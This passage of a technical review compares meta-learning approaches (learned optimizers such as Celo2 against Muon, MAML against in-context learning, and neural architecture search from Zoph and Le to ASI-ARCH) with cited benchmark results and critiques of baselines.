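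On language models, Celo2 trained with ELO achieved a lower loss than Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights, which is the best evidence so far that an outer loop can add something to Muon's design. At 1.3 billion weights Muon had the lower loss, although ELO still improved on the original Celo2.

The result at 1.3 billion weights matters more than the two wins. It is the closest to the training runs that advance AI, and it is also the cleanest test, because both wins came on tasks that had influenced the design. Huang and colleagues had picked Muon as the expert by comparing results on the 30-million-weight model, and they chose the restart probability using the 124-million-weight one. These choices probably gave the learned optimizer only a small advantage, but Muon's only benefit from those tasks was ordinary tuning.

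Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest adding scaling rules like those in μLO, and they consider larger-scale meta-training crucial for better generalization, though they lacked the compute to try it. A hundred times as much meta-training would still take only about 640 GPU-hours, which any large AI company could easily afford. The version that lost to Muon was therefore meta-trained with very little compute, and its loss is weak evidence about the method's limits.

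### Muon and Lion as rivals

Muon has already worked well at scales that no learned optimizer has approached. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon trains models with several billion weights about twice as efficiently as AdamW, and lists the Kimi K2 line of frontier language models among its users. One early large test was Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active at a time. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonlight was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments), over 400 times as many as in Celo2's largest test.

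Researchers also keep improving Muon by hand. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes a modified version that reached a well-tuned Muon's final loss 1.33 times as fast, measured in steps. That gain is far larger than Celo2's 0.0005, and it required no meta-training. Learned optimizers can adopt such improvements, as Celo2 did, so they won't necessarily fall behind. But the learned part then has to add something that the latest hand-designed version lacks.

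All of these language-model comparisons use pretraining loss, which may also be a poor guide to how useful the finished model is. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon consistently gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but with enough pretraining data, the models pretrained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning, judged by how much they learned and how much they forgot. The larger the model, the less pretraining data it took for AdamW to pull ahead. Learned optimizers could have the same problem, and meta-training that rewards only low training loss would not prevent it.

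Lion, from 2023, is also the product of an outer loop, but of a very different kind. Instead of tuning the weights of a small network, researchers at Google searched over short computer programs and then simplified the best one. The result fits in a few lines of code. Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of past ones and keeps only the sign, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down:

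new w = w − η · sign(β · m + (1 − β) · g)

where m is the running average, g is the gradient and β sets the mix. (The formula leaves out weight decay.) It stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

Lion remains a common baseline but has not replaced AdamW, which was still the standard optimizer for language models in 2026. Muon has become AdamW's main challenger. *OLion* (2026) combines the mathematical ideas behind Lion and Muon in a new optimizer, which reduced the loss faster than Lion, Muon or AdamW on language models with up to 7 billion weights.

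This points to an advantage of searching over programs. People can read a short formula, work out why it helps, build on it, and use it without a special library. A learned network with a few hundred parameters is much harder to understand, so researchers who want to improve it mostly have to change the components around it and repeat the meta-training.

### Running costs and adoption

The extra time a learned optimizer takes per step depends heavily on the code and the hardware. Janson and colleagues report that one step of the 355-million-weight language model takes about 610 milliseconds with Adam on a single A100 GPU with a small batch. A straightforward PyTorch version of VeLO takes almost five times as long. Custom GPU code reduces VeLO's time to 874 milliseconds, which is 43% more than Adam's.

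This overhead shrinks as batches grow, and developers can also split the optimizer's work across chips. When Janson and colleagues split it across four H100 GPUs for a model with 125 million weights, steps took 13% longer with VeLO than with Adam, 9% longer with a simpler learned optimizer, and about 2% longer with Muon.

Celo2's small network adds almost nothing to the running time, and Celo2-base is as fast as Adam. Orthogonalization makes each step of the full version take about 1.3 times as long, so it saves time only if it reaches the same loss in at least 23% fewer steps than AdamW. A better implementation could probably reduce this slowdown, since Muon performs the same operation with little overhead in the four-GPU test. The full version also stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Adam stores three.

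Learned optimizers can now be meta-trained with so little compute that compute can't fully explain why so few people use them. Moudgil and colleagues blame poor meta-generalization and the compute needed for meta-training. Celo2 has largely removed the second obstacle, and it can replace Adam in existing JAX code with a one-line change. But its users still have to tune a learning rate, as they would with Muon, and Muon has better results on large models.

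## MAML and in-context learning: from explicit to implicit learning to learn

Unlike a learned optimizer, which changes how a network's weights are updated, MAML keeps ordinary gradient descent and changes the weights from which training starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine designed it for tasks with only a few examples, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). The idea was very influential, but within three years other researchers had used conventional training to match such methods on standard image tests. At about the same time, large language models proved capable of in-context learning, although nobody had designed an outer training loop to produce it.

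### How MAML works

In MAML, φ is the set of starting weights. For each task i, the inner loop takes a gradient step on a few training examples. The outer loop then measures the loss on other examples from the same task and adjusts φ:

w_i = φ − α · ∇L_i(φ)

new φ = φ − β · ∇_φ Σ_i L_i(w_i)

Here ∇ is the gradient, and α and β are the learning rates of the inner and outer loops. The outer loop evaluates w_i, the weights after learning, so φ itself can perform badly on every task as long as one gradient step makes it perform well. Conventional pretraining on the same tasks evaluates φ directly.

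Finn and colleagues showed the difference with sine waves of varying height and phase. A network pretrained on all the waves got contradictory targets, because the same input has a different correct output on each wave. It overfitted badly when the researchers fine-tuned it on a handful of points. With MAML's starting weights, the same network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it filled in the other half, so it had learned that the curves repeat.

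The best-known test was miniImageNet, a set of small photos of 100 kinds of object, 64 of which are for meta-training. A test task might supply one labeled photo each of five kinds not used in meta-training, such as a dog, a cat, a frog, a cupcake and a phone. The network takes a few gradient steps on those five photos and then sorts new photos into the five classes. Guessing would get 20% right. MAML got 48.7% right with one photo of each kind and 63.1% with five, compared with 28.9% and 49.8% for the fine-tuning baseline.

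MAML's inner loop lasts only a few steps, compared with thousands for VeLO, so the outer gradient has little chance to explode. Computing it still means differentiating through the inner gradient, which requires second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, accuracy with one photo per class fell only slightly, to 48.1%, and the computation ran about a third faster.

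### What the inner loop contributes

MAML's starting weights might be good because a few steps can reshape the whole network to suit a new task, or because they already detect features, such as textures and shapes, that are so useful that the network hardly needs to change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by freezing layers of a MAML-trained network during the inner loop. The final layer, called the head, has to change because its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. With every other layer frozen, accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

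The researchers also compared each layer's outputs before and after the inner loop, on a scale where 1 means identical. The layers below the head scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern had already appeared a third of the way through meta-training.

They then removed the inner loop from meta-training too, except for the head, and called this version ANIL ("almost no inner loop"). It scored 46.7% and 61.5%, about the same as MAML, and each training iteration was 1.7 times as fast. It matched or beat MAML on simple simulated-robot tasks. Finally, they discarded the head at test time and classified each new photo by how closely its features matched those of the labeled ones. With no adaptation, the network scored 48.0% and 62.2%.

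So the inner loop did very little learning on these tests. The outer loop still mattered because it had produced the features. Raghu and colleagues also trained the same small network as an ordinary classifier and compared features in the same way. It scored 39.7% with one example, against 48.4% after MAML training. This left open whether better ordinary training could produce equally good features.

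### Simple baselines catch up

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) re-implemented several meta-learning methods and compared them with a simple baseline under the same conditions. The baseline trains a normal classifier on all the meta-training classes, freezes everything below the head, and fits a new head to the few examples of each new task. Earlier versions lacked data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and color changes) and overfitted as a result. Adding it raised the five-example score from 54.5% to 62.5%, level with MAML. A second version, whose head compares only the directions of feature vectors, beat MAML with both one example and five.

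In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a deeper network and, for each new task, fitted a plain logistic regression to its frozen features. This matched MetaOptNet, the best meta-learning method they compared on the same network. They improved the result further through self-distillation, in which they trained a second copy of the network to imitate the first.

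| Study | Method | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, small network | Fine-tuning baseline | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| | MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, small network | Ordinary classifier, new head | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| | Same, comparing directions | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| | MAML, re-implemented | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| Tian and colleagues, deeper network | Ordinary classifier, logistic regression | 62.0% | 79.6% |
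| | Same, with self-distillation | 64.8% | 82.1% |
| | MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% |

Using a deeper network seems to have raised accuracy far more than choosing between meta-learning and ordinary training did. The table also shows that, as with learned optimizers, much of the reported advantage of meta-learning came from a weak baseline.

MAML did worst on the tasks that most required meta-generalization. When Chen and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on bird species, the ordinary classifier with a new head scored 65.6% and MAML scored 51.3%. Part of the reason was that MAML took only a few inner steps. Its results improved considerably with 100 steps, so changing the network more did help on unfamiliar material. *Meta-ticket* (2022) offers some support for this, reporting that BOIL, a variant of MAML that relies on rapid learning, beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images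 come from a different domain. The finding of feature reuse therefore applies to familiar benchmarks and may not hold for all meta-learning.

Pretraining nonetheless took over much of the field. According to *Robust Meta-Representation Learning via Global Label Inference and Classification* (2022), it dominated the top entries in a 2021 meta-learning contest. *The Role of Global Labels in Few-Shot Classification* (2021) gives a mathematical reason: pretraining works because its loss is an upper bound on the meta-learning loss. Lowering the pretraining loss therefore limits how high the meta-learning loss can be, without optimizing it directly.

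### In-context learning without a designed outer loop

Language models took this much further. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, a large model will usually supply the French. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes this kind of in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't.

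GPT-3's developers had trained it only to predict the next token. The objective is:

choose φ to minimize the average, over documents and positions t, of the loss on token t given tokens 1 to t − 1

Training a language model to predict the next token has the same structure as the two-level problem. The outer loop adjusts the weights φ, and each document is a task, with the earlier tokens as its training data and the next token as its test. A model that can work out a document's topic, style or format from its opening will predict the rest better, so training favors weights that let the model learn quickly from earlier tokens. A web-scale corpus also contains an enormous variety of documents, which provides the range of tasks that VeLO's designers had to generate with a program.

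This arrangement also avoids the problem of amortization. One training run produces both the knowledge and the ability to learn from a prompt, so the outer loop requires no training beyond the single-run baseline.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

If a transformer's forward pass (the computation from input to output) is an inner loop, we should be able to identify which learning algorithm it runs. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified transformer layer can perform exactly one step of gradient descent.

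For example, suppose the prompt contains two input-output pairs from an unknown rule y = w·x, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), and then asks for y when x = 3. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step on the average of half the squared errors moves w to 0.2 × (1·2 + 2·4)/2 = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can get the same number without computing w. It multiplies the query's x value by each example's x value, which gives 3 and 6. It uses these as weights on the y values, which gives 3·2 + 6·4 = 30, and multiplies by 0.2/2 to get 3. The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. The layer must be "linear", meaning it omits the softmax, a step in which standard attention rescales its weights to sum to one.

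von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear layer on random problems of this type, with ten input numbers and ten examples each. Its loss was the same as that of one gradient step, its predictions were nearly identical, and the match held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Deeper versions did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a later theoretical result by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best possible single layer takes one step of a gradient descent that rescales different directions, and each further layer can add a step.

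In-context learning is also directly linked to MAML, which mostly reuses features, so that its inner loop amounts to fitting a linear model on top of them. A transformer block can do the same in one forward pass. Its feed-forward layer computes the features, and its attention layer performs the gradient step.

These results come from small models trained on regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) went further in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, arguing that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They found that in-context learning and real fine-tuning behaved similarly in several respects.

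### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that being able to run gradient descent doesn't mean a model actually runs it. The small models had trained only on lists of examples from the same family of problems used in the test, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights are also unrealistic. In a model of LLaMA-7B's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the key matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

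Another difference is that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while language models are highly sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues found them more sensitive than versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, though a model could still be running a rough or order-dependent version.

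Their main experiment gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The two methods' predictions consistently overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. But fine-tuning runs with different settings mostly disagreed with each other too, so the low overlap is weaker evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning than it first appears. The researchers fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, while in the theory a forward pass takes about one step per layer. They also could not check every part of the network that might be acting as the inner model.

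The difference in data efficiency is more telling. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on eight examples of a news-classification task gave 42% accuracy, and 512 examples gave 69%. In-context learning reached comparable accuracy with far fewer examples. Pretraining might have produced a better learning algorithm than gradient descent, but Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead recognize the task from the examples and then use what it already knows. A model pretrained on many news stories would already know what a sports story is, so it would only need to learn that sports is one of the labels.

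The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to a more realistic setting, classification with standard softmax attention. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) looks for several mechanisms instead of one. Several mechanisms seem more plausible for large language models, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their account to explain only part of a complex process.

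### Replaced or absorbed?

A forecaster can read this history in two ways. The first is that two-level training failed, since researchers built outer loops to make networks learn quickly, but one large model with broad knowledge worked better. The forecaster should then expect new two-level methods to be outperformed in the same way. The second is that two-level training succeeded in a less obvious form, because pretraining is itself an outer loop and it produced in-context learning. In that case the record includes one enormous success, and improving how the model learns in context may bring further gains.

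The GPT-3 paper calls in-context learning the inner loop, while the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pretrained model the inner loop and says the prompt's examples guide the outer loop. These definitions can't settle the disagreement that matters, which is whether the model learns from the examples or only recognizes a task it already knows.

Testing models on rules that their training data could not have contained would separate the two readings. Researchers could invent such rules, vary the number of examples in the prompt, and repeat the test on models with increasing amounts of pretraining. If accuracy rises with more examples, and models with more pretraining need fewer of them, pretraining has produced a general learner. If examples help only when the rule resembles something in the training data, the large model is relying on knowledge from pretraining instead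 of having learned to learn.

The evidence leans towards absorption, at least for simple rules. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 learned numerical relationships from examples about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. It also did better on later problems in a prompt than on the first, so its in-context learning improved with practice while its weights stayed the same. GPT-3 had surely met linear relationships before, but recognizing one wouldn't have given it the particular numbers. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes more generally that a problem can be new to the inner learner but familiar to the outer training process. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise links success to how closely the pretraining tasks match the test tasks, which is the old problem of meta-generalization.

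If pretraining only partly teaches a model how to learn, an explicit outer loop might still help. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (Africa, Weiss et al., 2025) describes mixing MAML into the training of four language models with 11 million to 570 million weights. Between ordinary updates, each model practiced guessing which of 32 words was missing from a sentence after seeing four examples of each word. The models reached a given training loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as conventionally trained models, but all except the smallest did worse on separate test text. The largest had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 66.6, against 49.9 without MAML, though it was somewhat better at learning to pick out names of people and places.

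Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, had more success by giving the outer loop a narrower task. Like Hope and other self-modifying networks, their model keeps learning as it reads. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, and after every 1,000 tokens the model takes a gradient step that stores what it has read in some of its weights. As in MAML, the outer loop trains the starting weights for low loss after those steps. In a toy version without attention, the same steps barely helped from ordinary starting weights, but with meta-learned starting weights the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

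With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the method reached a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. This is the best evidence here that an explicit outer loop can still be useful in language models, but the gain is mainly in speed on long texts. Tandon and colleagues matched the models on size and training data, not on total training compute, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat the single-run baseline.

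## Neural architecture search: from trained controllers to language-model agents

VeLO's outer loop learns an update rule and MAML's learns starting weights, but in both cases people still design the network. In neural architecture search, the outer loop designs the network by choosing what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Researchers in this field have repeatedly compared the outer loop with random choice, and it has often done only slightly better.

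### A controller that learns from accuracy

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built the first large system at Google. Its outer loop is a controller, a small recurrent network that outputs an architecture as a list of choices. For each layer of an image classifier in turn, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into that layer.

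The system then builds the network that the list describes and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten classes. The network's accuracy on 5,000 other images, cubed, is the controller's reward R. The controller learns by trial and error:

controller update ∝ average over architectures of (R − b) · ∇ log P(architecture)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to that list of choices, and b is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose b is 0.73. A network that gets 92% of the images right earns 0.92³ = 0.78, so the update makes each of its design choices a little more likely. A network that gets 88% right earns 0.68, and its choices become less likely. The controller never differentiates through the inner training, which spares it the exploding gradients that trouble learned optimizers. But each complete training run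 gives it only one number to learn from.

The search ran on 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 architectures. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says it took two weeks, while *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) says 28 days. These durations imply a total of 11,200 to 22,400 GPU-days. The higher figure is about 540,000 GPU-hours. VeLO later used roughly five times as many chip-hours, on faster chips.

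The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, against 3.74% for the comparable version of DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network. Another version of DenseNet reached 3.46%. The search did better on language. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, a recurrent network it designed had a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best.

People did much of the work on the image network. Zoph and Le decided where its pooling layers (which shrink the image) would go, and had the controller design blocks of three layers at a time. At the end they manually added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. That reduction was about nine times the network's final lead over DenseNet.

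Zoph and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by narrowing the search. Their controller designed only two small building blocks, called cells, and people decided how to stack them. The search took 2,000 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. When the researchers stacked more copies of the best cell to make a network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, it reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less computation. So the cell, unlike VeLO's update rule, kept its advantage on a much bigger task than the one used to find it.

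### Weight sharing

Training thousands of networks and discarding each one's weights after measuring its accuracy is wasteful. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights and reuses them. ENAS builds one large network that contains every architecture in the search as a subnetwork. Each operation in the large network has its own weights, and every architecture that includes the operation shares them.

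ENAS alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass over the data, using architectures that the controller samples. It then freezes the weights and trains the controller, scoring each sampled architecture on validation data without training it first. After the search, the researchers sampled several architectures and trained the best-scoring one from scratch.

The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU and used over 1,000 times less compute than before. The resulting network had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a network of similar size built from Zoph and colleagues' cell.

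Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Where a connection in the cell could use any of several operations, DARTS computes all of them and blends the results in adjustable proportions, which a set of numbers α determines. Since α can change smoothly, gradient descent can optimize it. The problem is then the two-level problem in its textbook form:

choose α to minimize L_val(w*(α), α)

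where w*(α) are the weights that minimize L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the losses on training and validation data. Finding w*(α) exactly would require training the network to convergence for every change in α. DARTS instead takes a single training step of size ξ and computes how α affects the validation loss after that step.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight problem, where L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. Full inner training would set w equal to α, making the outer loss (α − 1)², so the right answer is α = 1. The crudest shortcut is to treat w as fixed while adjusting α. The slope of L_val is then w − 2, and the process settles at w = α = 2, where the outer loss is 1 instead of 0. Looking ahead one training step of size ξ adds 2ξα to the slope, and the process settles at α = 2/(1 + 2ξ), which equals the correct value of 1 when ξ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 images,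 the same correction lowered the error rate from 3.00% to 2.76%.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search and the selection of the best cell took about five GPU-days.

### What weight sharing broke

These methods save compute, but they give the outer loop a worse signal. Shared weights can't suit every architecture, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. An architecture's score during the search therefore only roughly predicts how well it would do if trained on its own. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared the ranking from shared weights with the ranking from separate training and found some correlation. But the shared-weight ranking varied a lot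 between runs, and the architecture it put first was only about the 15th to 19th best when trained separately.

DARTS can fail more severely. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS with two options, a useful filter and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS selected the noise for five of the eight operations in a cell. In three more natural tests, it filled most of the cell with skip connections, which pass their input along unchanged.

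The team also built a search space of only 81 architectures and trained every one, so they knew which was best. DARTS found a nearly optimal architecture, then moved away from it after about 40 passes over the data. The validation error that DARTS was minimizing did not reveal this. The reason is partly that DARTS tunes a blend of operations and then keeps only a few of them. If the loss is very sensitive to small changes in the blend, removing the other operations hurts performance a lot.

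Zela and colleagues largely fixed the problem by stopping the search when this sensitivity rose. The final error rate fell from 6.95% to 4.17% in the test with noise, and from 4.66% to 3.05% in one of the others. The failure is still instructive for two-level training in general, because keeping the outer loop's compute manageable usually means optimizing a substitute for the real goal, and results on the substitute can still look good while the real results get worse.

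### Random search as the rival

The simplest alternative to a sophisticated architecture search is to draw architectures at random, test them and keep the best. Zoph and Le found that their controller beat this baseline. Later papers made the baseline too easy to beat. Pham and colleagues tried only one random architecture. Liu and colleagues tried 8 for language and 24 for images, and trained each one fully, which is an inefficient way to run a random search.

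Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and added early stopping. Their method trains each random architecture briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. This let them try over 300 architectures in two GPU-days on Penn Treebank, and over 700 in nine GPU-days on CIFAR-10. They also tested random search with shared weights, which is essentially ENAS without the controller. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table.

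| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as run by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, as re-tested by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Li and Talwalkar conclude that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. For Penn Treebank, this depends on which ENAS result is used. They could not reproduce the perplexity of 56.3 with the code and architecture that Pham and colleagues had released, and a version of the ENAS paper gives 55.8. For CIFAR-10, they compare ENAS's published error rate of 2.89% with 2.85%, the best of their own ten training runs. The average of those runs was 3.03%, slightly worse than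 ENAS. The fairest reading is that the two methods tied, which is still damaging for ENAS because its purpose is to search better than chance.

DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both Penn Treebank and CIFAR-10. Random search with shared weights came very close to DARTS, but its results varied. A second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error. On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed network with a perplexity of 54.4 beat every automated method in the comparison.

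Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences in 2018 and 2019. Six had public search code, but none had public random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 exactly. Most also reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a lucky run.

Search can still be useful despite these results. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared weight-sharing search with random search on a series of larger and harder image tasks. The outcome depended on the problem, but weight sharing was substantially better on some large, realistic tasks.

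### Why the search space matters so much

Random search does well when nearly every architecture in the search space is good. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best 97.56%, and the average was 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23. The architecture that DARTS found reached 97.24%, within one standard deviation of the random architectures' average.

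The same team ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method's results with the average random architecture from the same space. The search did worse in 13 of the 40 cases. Differences this small are also hard to measure. When the researchers trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48.

Training methods mattered more than architecture. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) reports that standard tricks, such as longer training and more varied image distortions, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 3 points, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1 point. Zoph and colleagues' own results also show the effect of training methods. Blanking out a random patch of each training image cut their small network's error from 3.41% to 2.65%.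 A paper that improves both its training method and its search can therefore easily credit the search with gains that came from training.

Researchers contributed their own knowledge mainly by designing the search space. Zoph and colleagues chose operations that were common in earlier research and set the overall layout by hand. They acknowledged that random search was only slightly worse than their controller, and took this as evidence that the space was well constructed. Yang and colleagues replaced the operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately inferior set, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the layout matters more than the choice of operations.

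A search space like this excludes bad designs but also radically new ones. The attention layer, the central component of transformers, was not among the options in either Zoph and colleagues' search or DARTS, so neither could have found it with any amount of compute. For a forecaster, this limit is more serious than the tie with random search, because the architectural changes that matter most are the ones nobody has put in the search space.

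### ASI-ARCH: language models as the search method

Language models can search without a fixed list of options, because they can rewrite a network's code directly. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that the language model both widens the search space and searches it, so it is hard to tell which of the two is helping. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) adds that the model's proposals often lean towards a narrow set of patterns from its training data. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) tries to separate the effect of architecture changes from that of training settings by including a control in which the agent may change only the training settings.

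ASI-ARCH is a large test of the idea. Its developers, Xu, Liu and colleagues, gave it the task of improving linear attention (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025, since revised). In a standard transformer, every token attends to every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. With linear attention, computation grows only in proportion to length, usually with some loss of ability. The search started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear-attention model.

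Three agents, all built on existing language models, take turns:

1. The Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, four more from the next forty, and relevant notes from a library of about 150 entries that summarize roughly 100 human papers. It writes the code for a new design and explains the idea behind it. Automatic checks reject designs that repeat an old idea or let the model see future tokens.
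2. The Engineer trains the new model and tests it. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes, and a monitor stops runs that are more than twice as slow as the baseline or have a suspiciously low loss.
3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down what seems to have helped or hurt.

A shared memory stores the designs, scores and analyses for later rounds. The language models' weights never change, so everything the outer loop learns is in this memory.

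Each design's score is the average of three parts:

score = ⅓ · [s(improvement in loss) + s(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

The function s compresses large improvements so that no single measure dominates. The judge is a language model that rates the design for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance, so a third of the score is subjective. The judge's influence grew after about 900 experiments, when further gains in the measured parts were barely raising the score.

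The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, each trained on a billion tokens, and used about 10,000 GPU-hours. It produced 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art for linear attention. They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

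The table shows average accuracy at the largest size. The search used the first group of benchmarks to choose designs, but not the second.

| Model | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

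ASI-ARCH's best design scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong hand-designed alternative, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The claim that ASI-ARCH's gain was nearly three times as large as Mamba2's comes from this comparison.

### How much of the gain is real

Gated DeltaNet is a published improvement on DeltaNet, yet it scores 0.58 points lower in the table. In the same paper's tests of models with 340 million weights, it scored almost a point higher. Much of the reversal comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Gated DeltaNet does 6.6 points worse, enough to lower its average by 0.47 points. It also loses 5 points on a reading test. Scores on that test move in steps of about 0.83, which suggests that it has 120 questions and that the loss amounts to six answers. If one benchmark and a few answers on another can shift the averages this much, a lead of 0.97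 points from one training run per model is not strong evidence.

The lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search but by only 0.25 on the new ones. Picking the best of five finalists after seeing the results also inflates the lead, which averaged 0.56 points across the five. But all five scored above DeltaNet overall. They also did better on perplexity, which is usually steadier than benchmark accuracy. The best design had a perplexity of 15.77 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. ASI-ARCH probably did find real improvements, though smaller ones than the headline figure.

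Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, but the finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text. The single-run baseline would give DeltaNet that extra text, plus the compute used in the search. If the reported speeds are for one GPU, a DeltaNet run of this size takes about 820 GPU-hours, so the search alone used about as much compute as 12 such runs, and the whole project about as much as 24. A developer would have to reuse the new design many times, or at a much larger scale, to make up for that compute.

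The advantage also seems to shrink as models grow. The best design's lead over Gated DeltaNet in training loss was 0.145 at 20 million weights and 0.072 at 340 million. For another finalist, ContentSharpRouter, the lead fell from 0.255 to 0.054. The larger models trained on the same billion tokens as the smaller ones, far fewer than they could use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But no test went beyond 1.3 billion weights, and at that size the learned optimizer Celo2 had already lost the lead over Muon that it held on smaller models.

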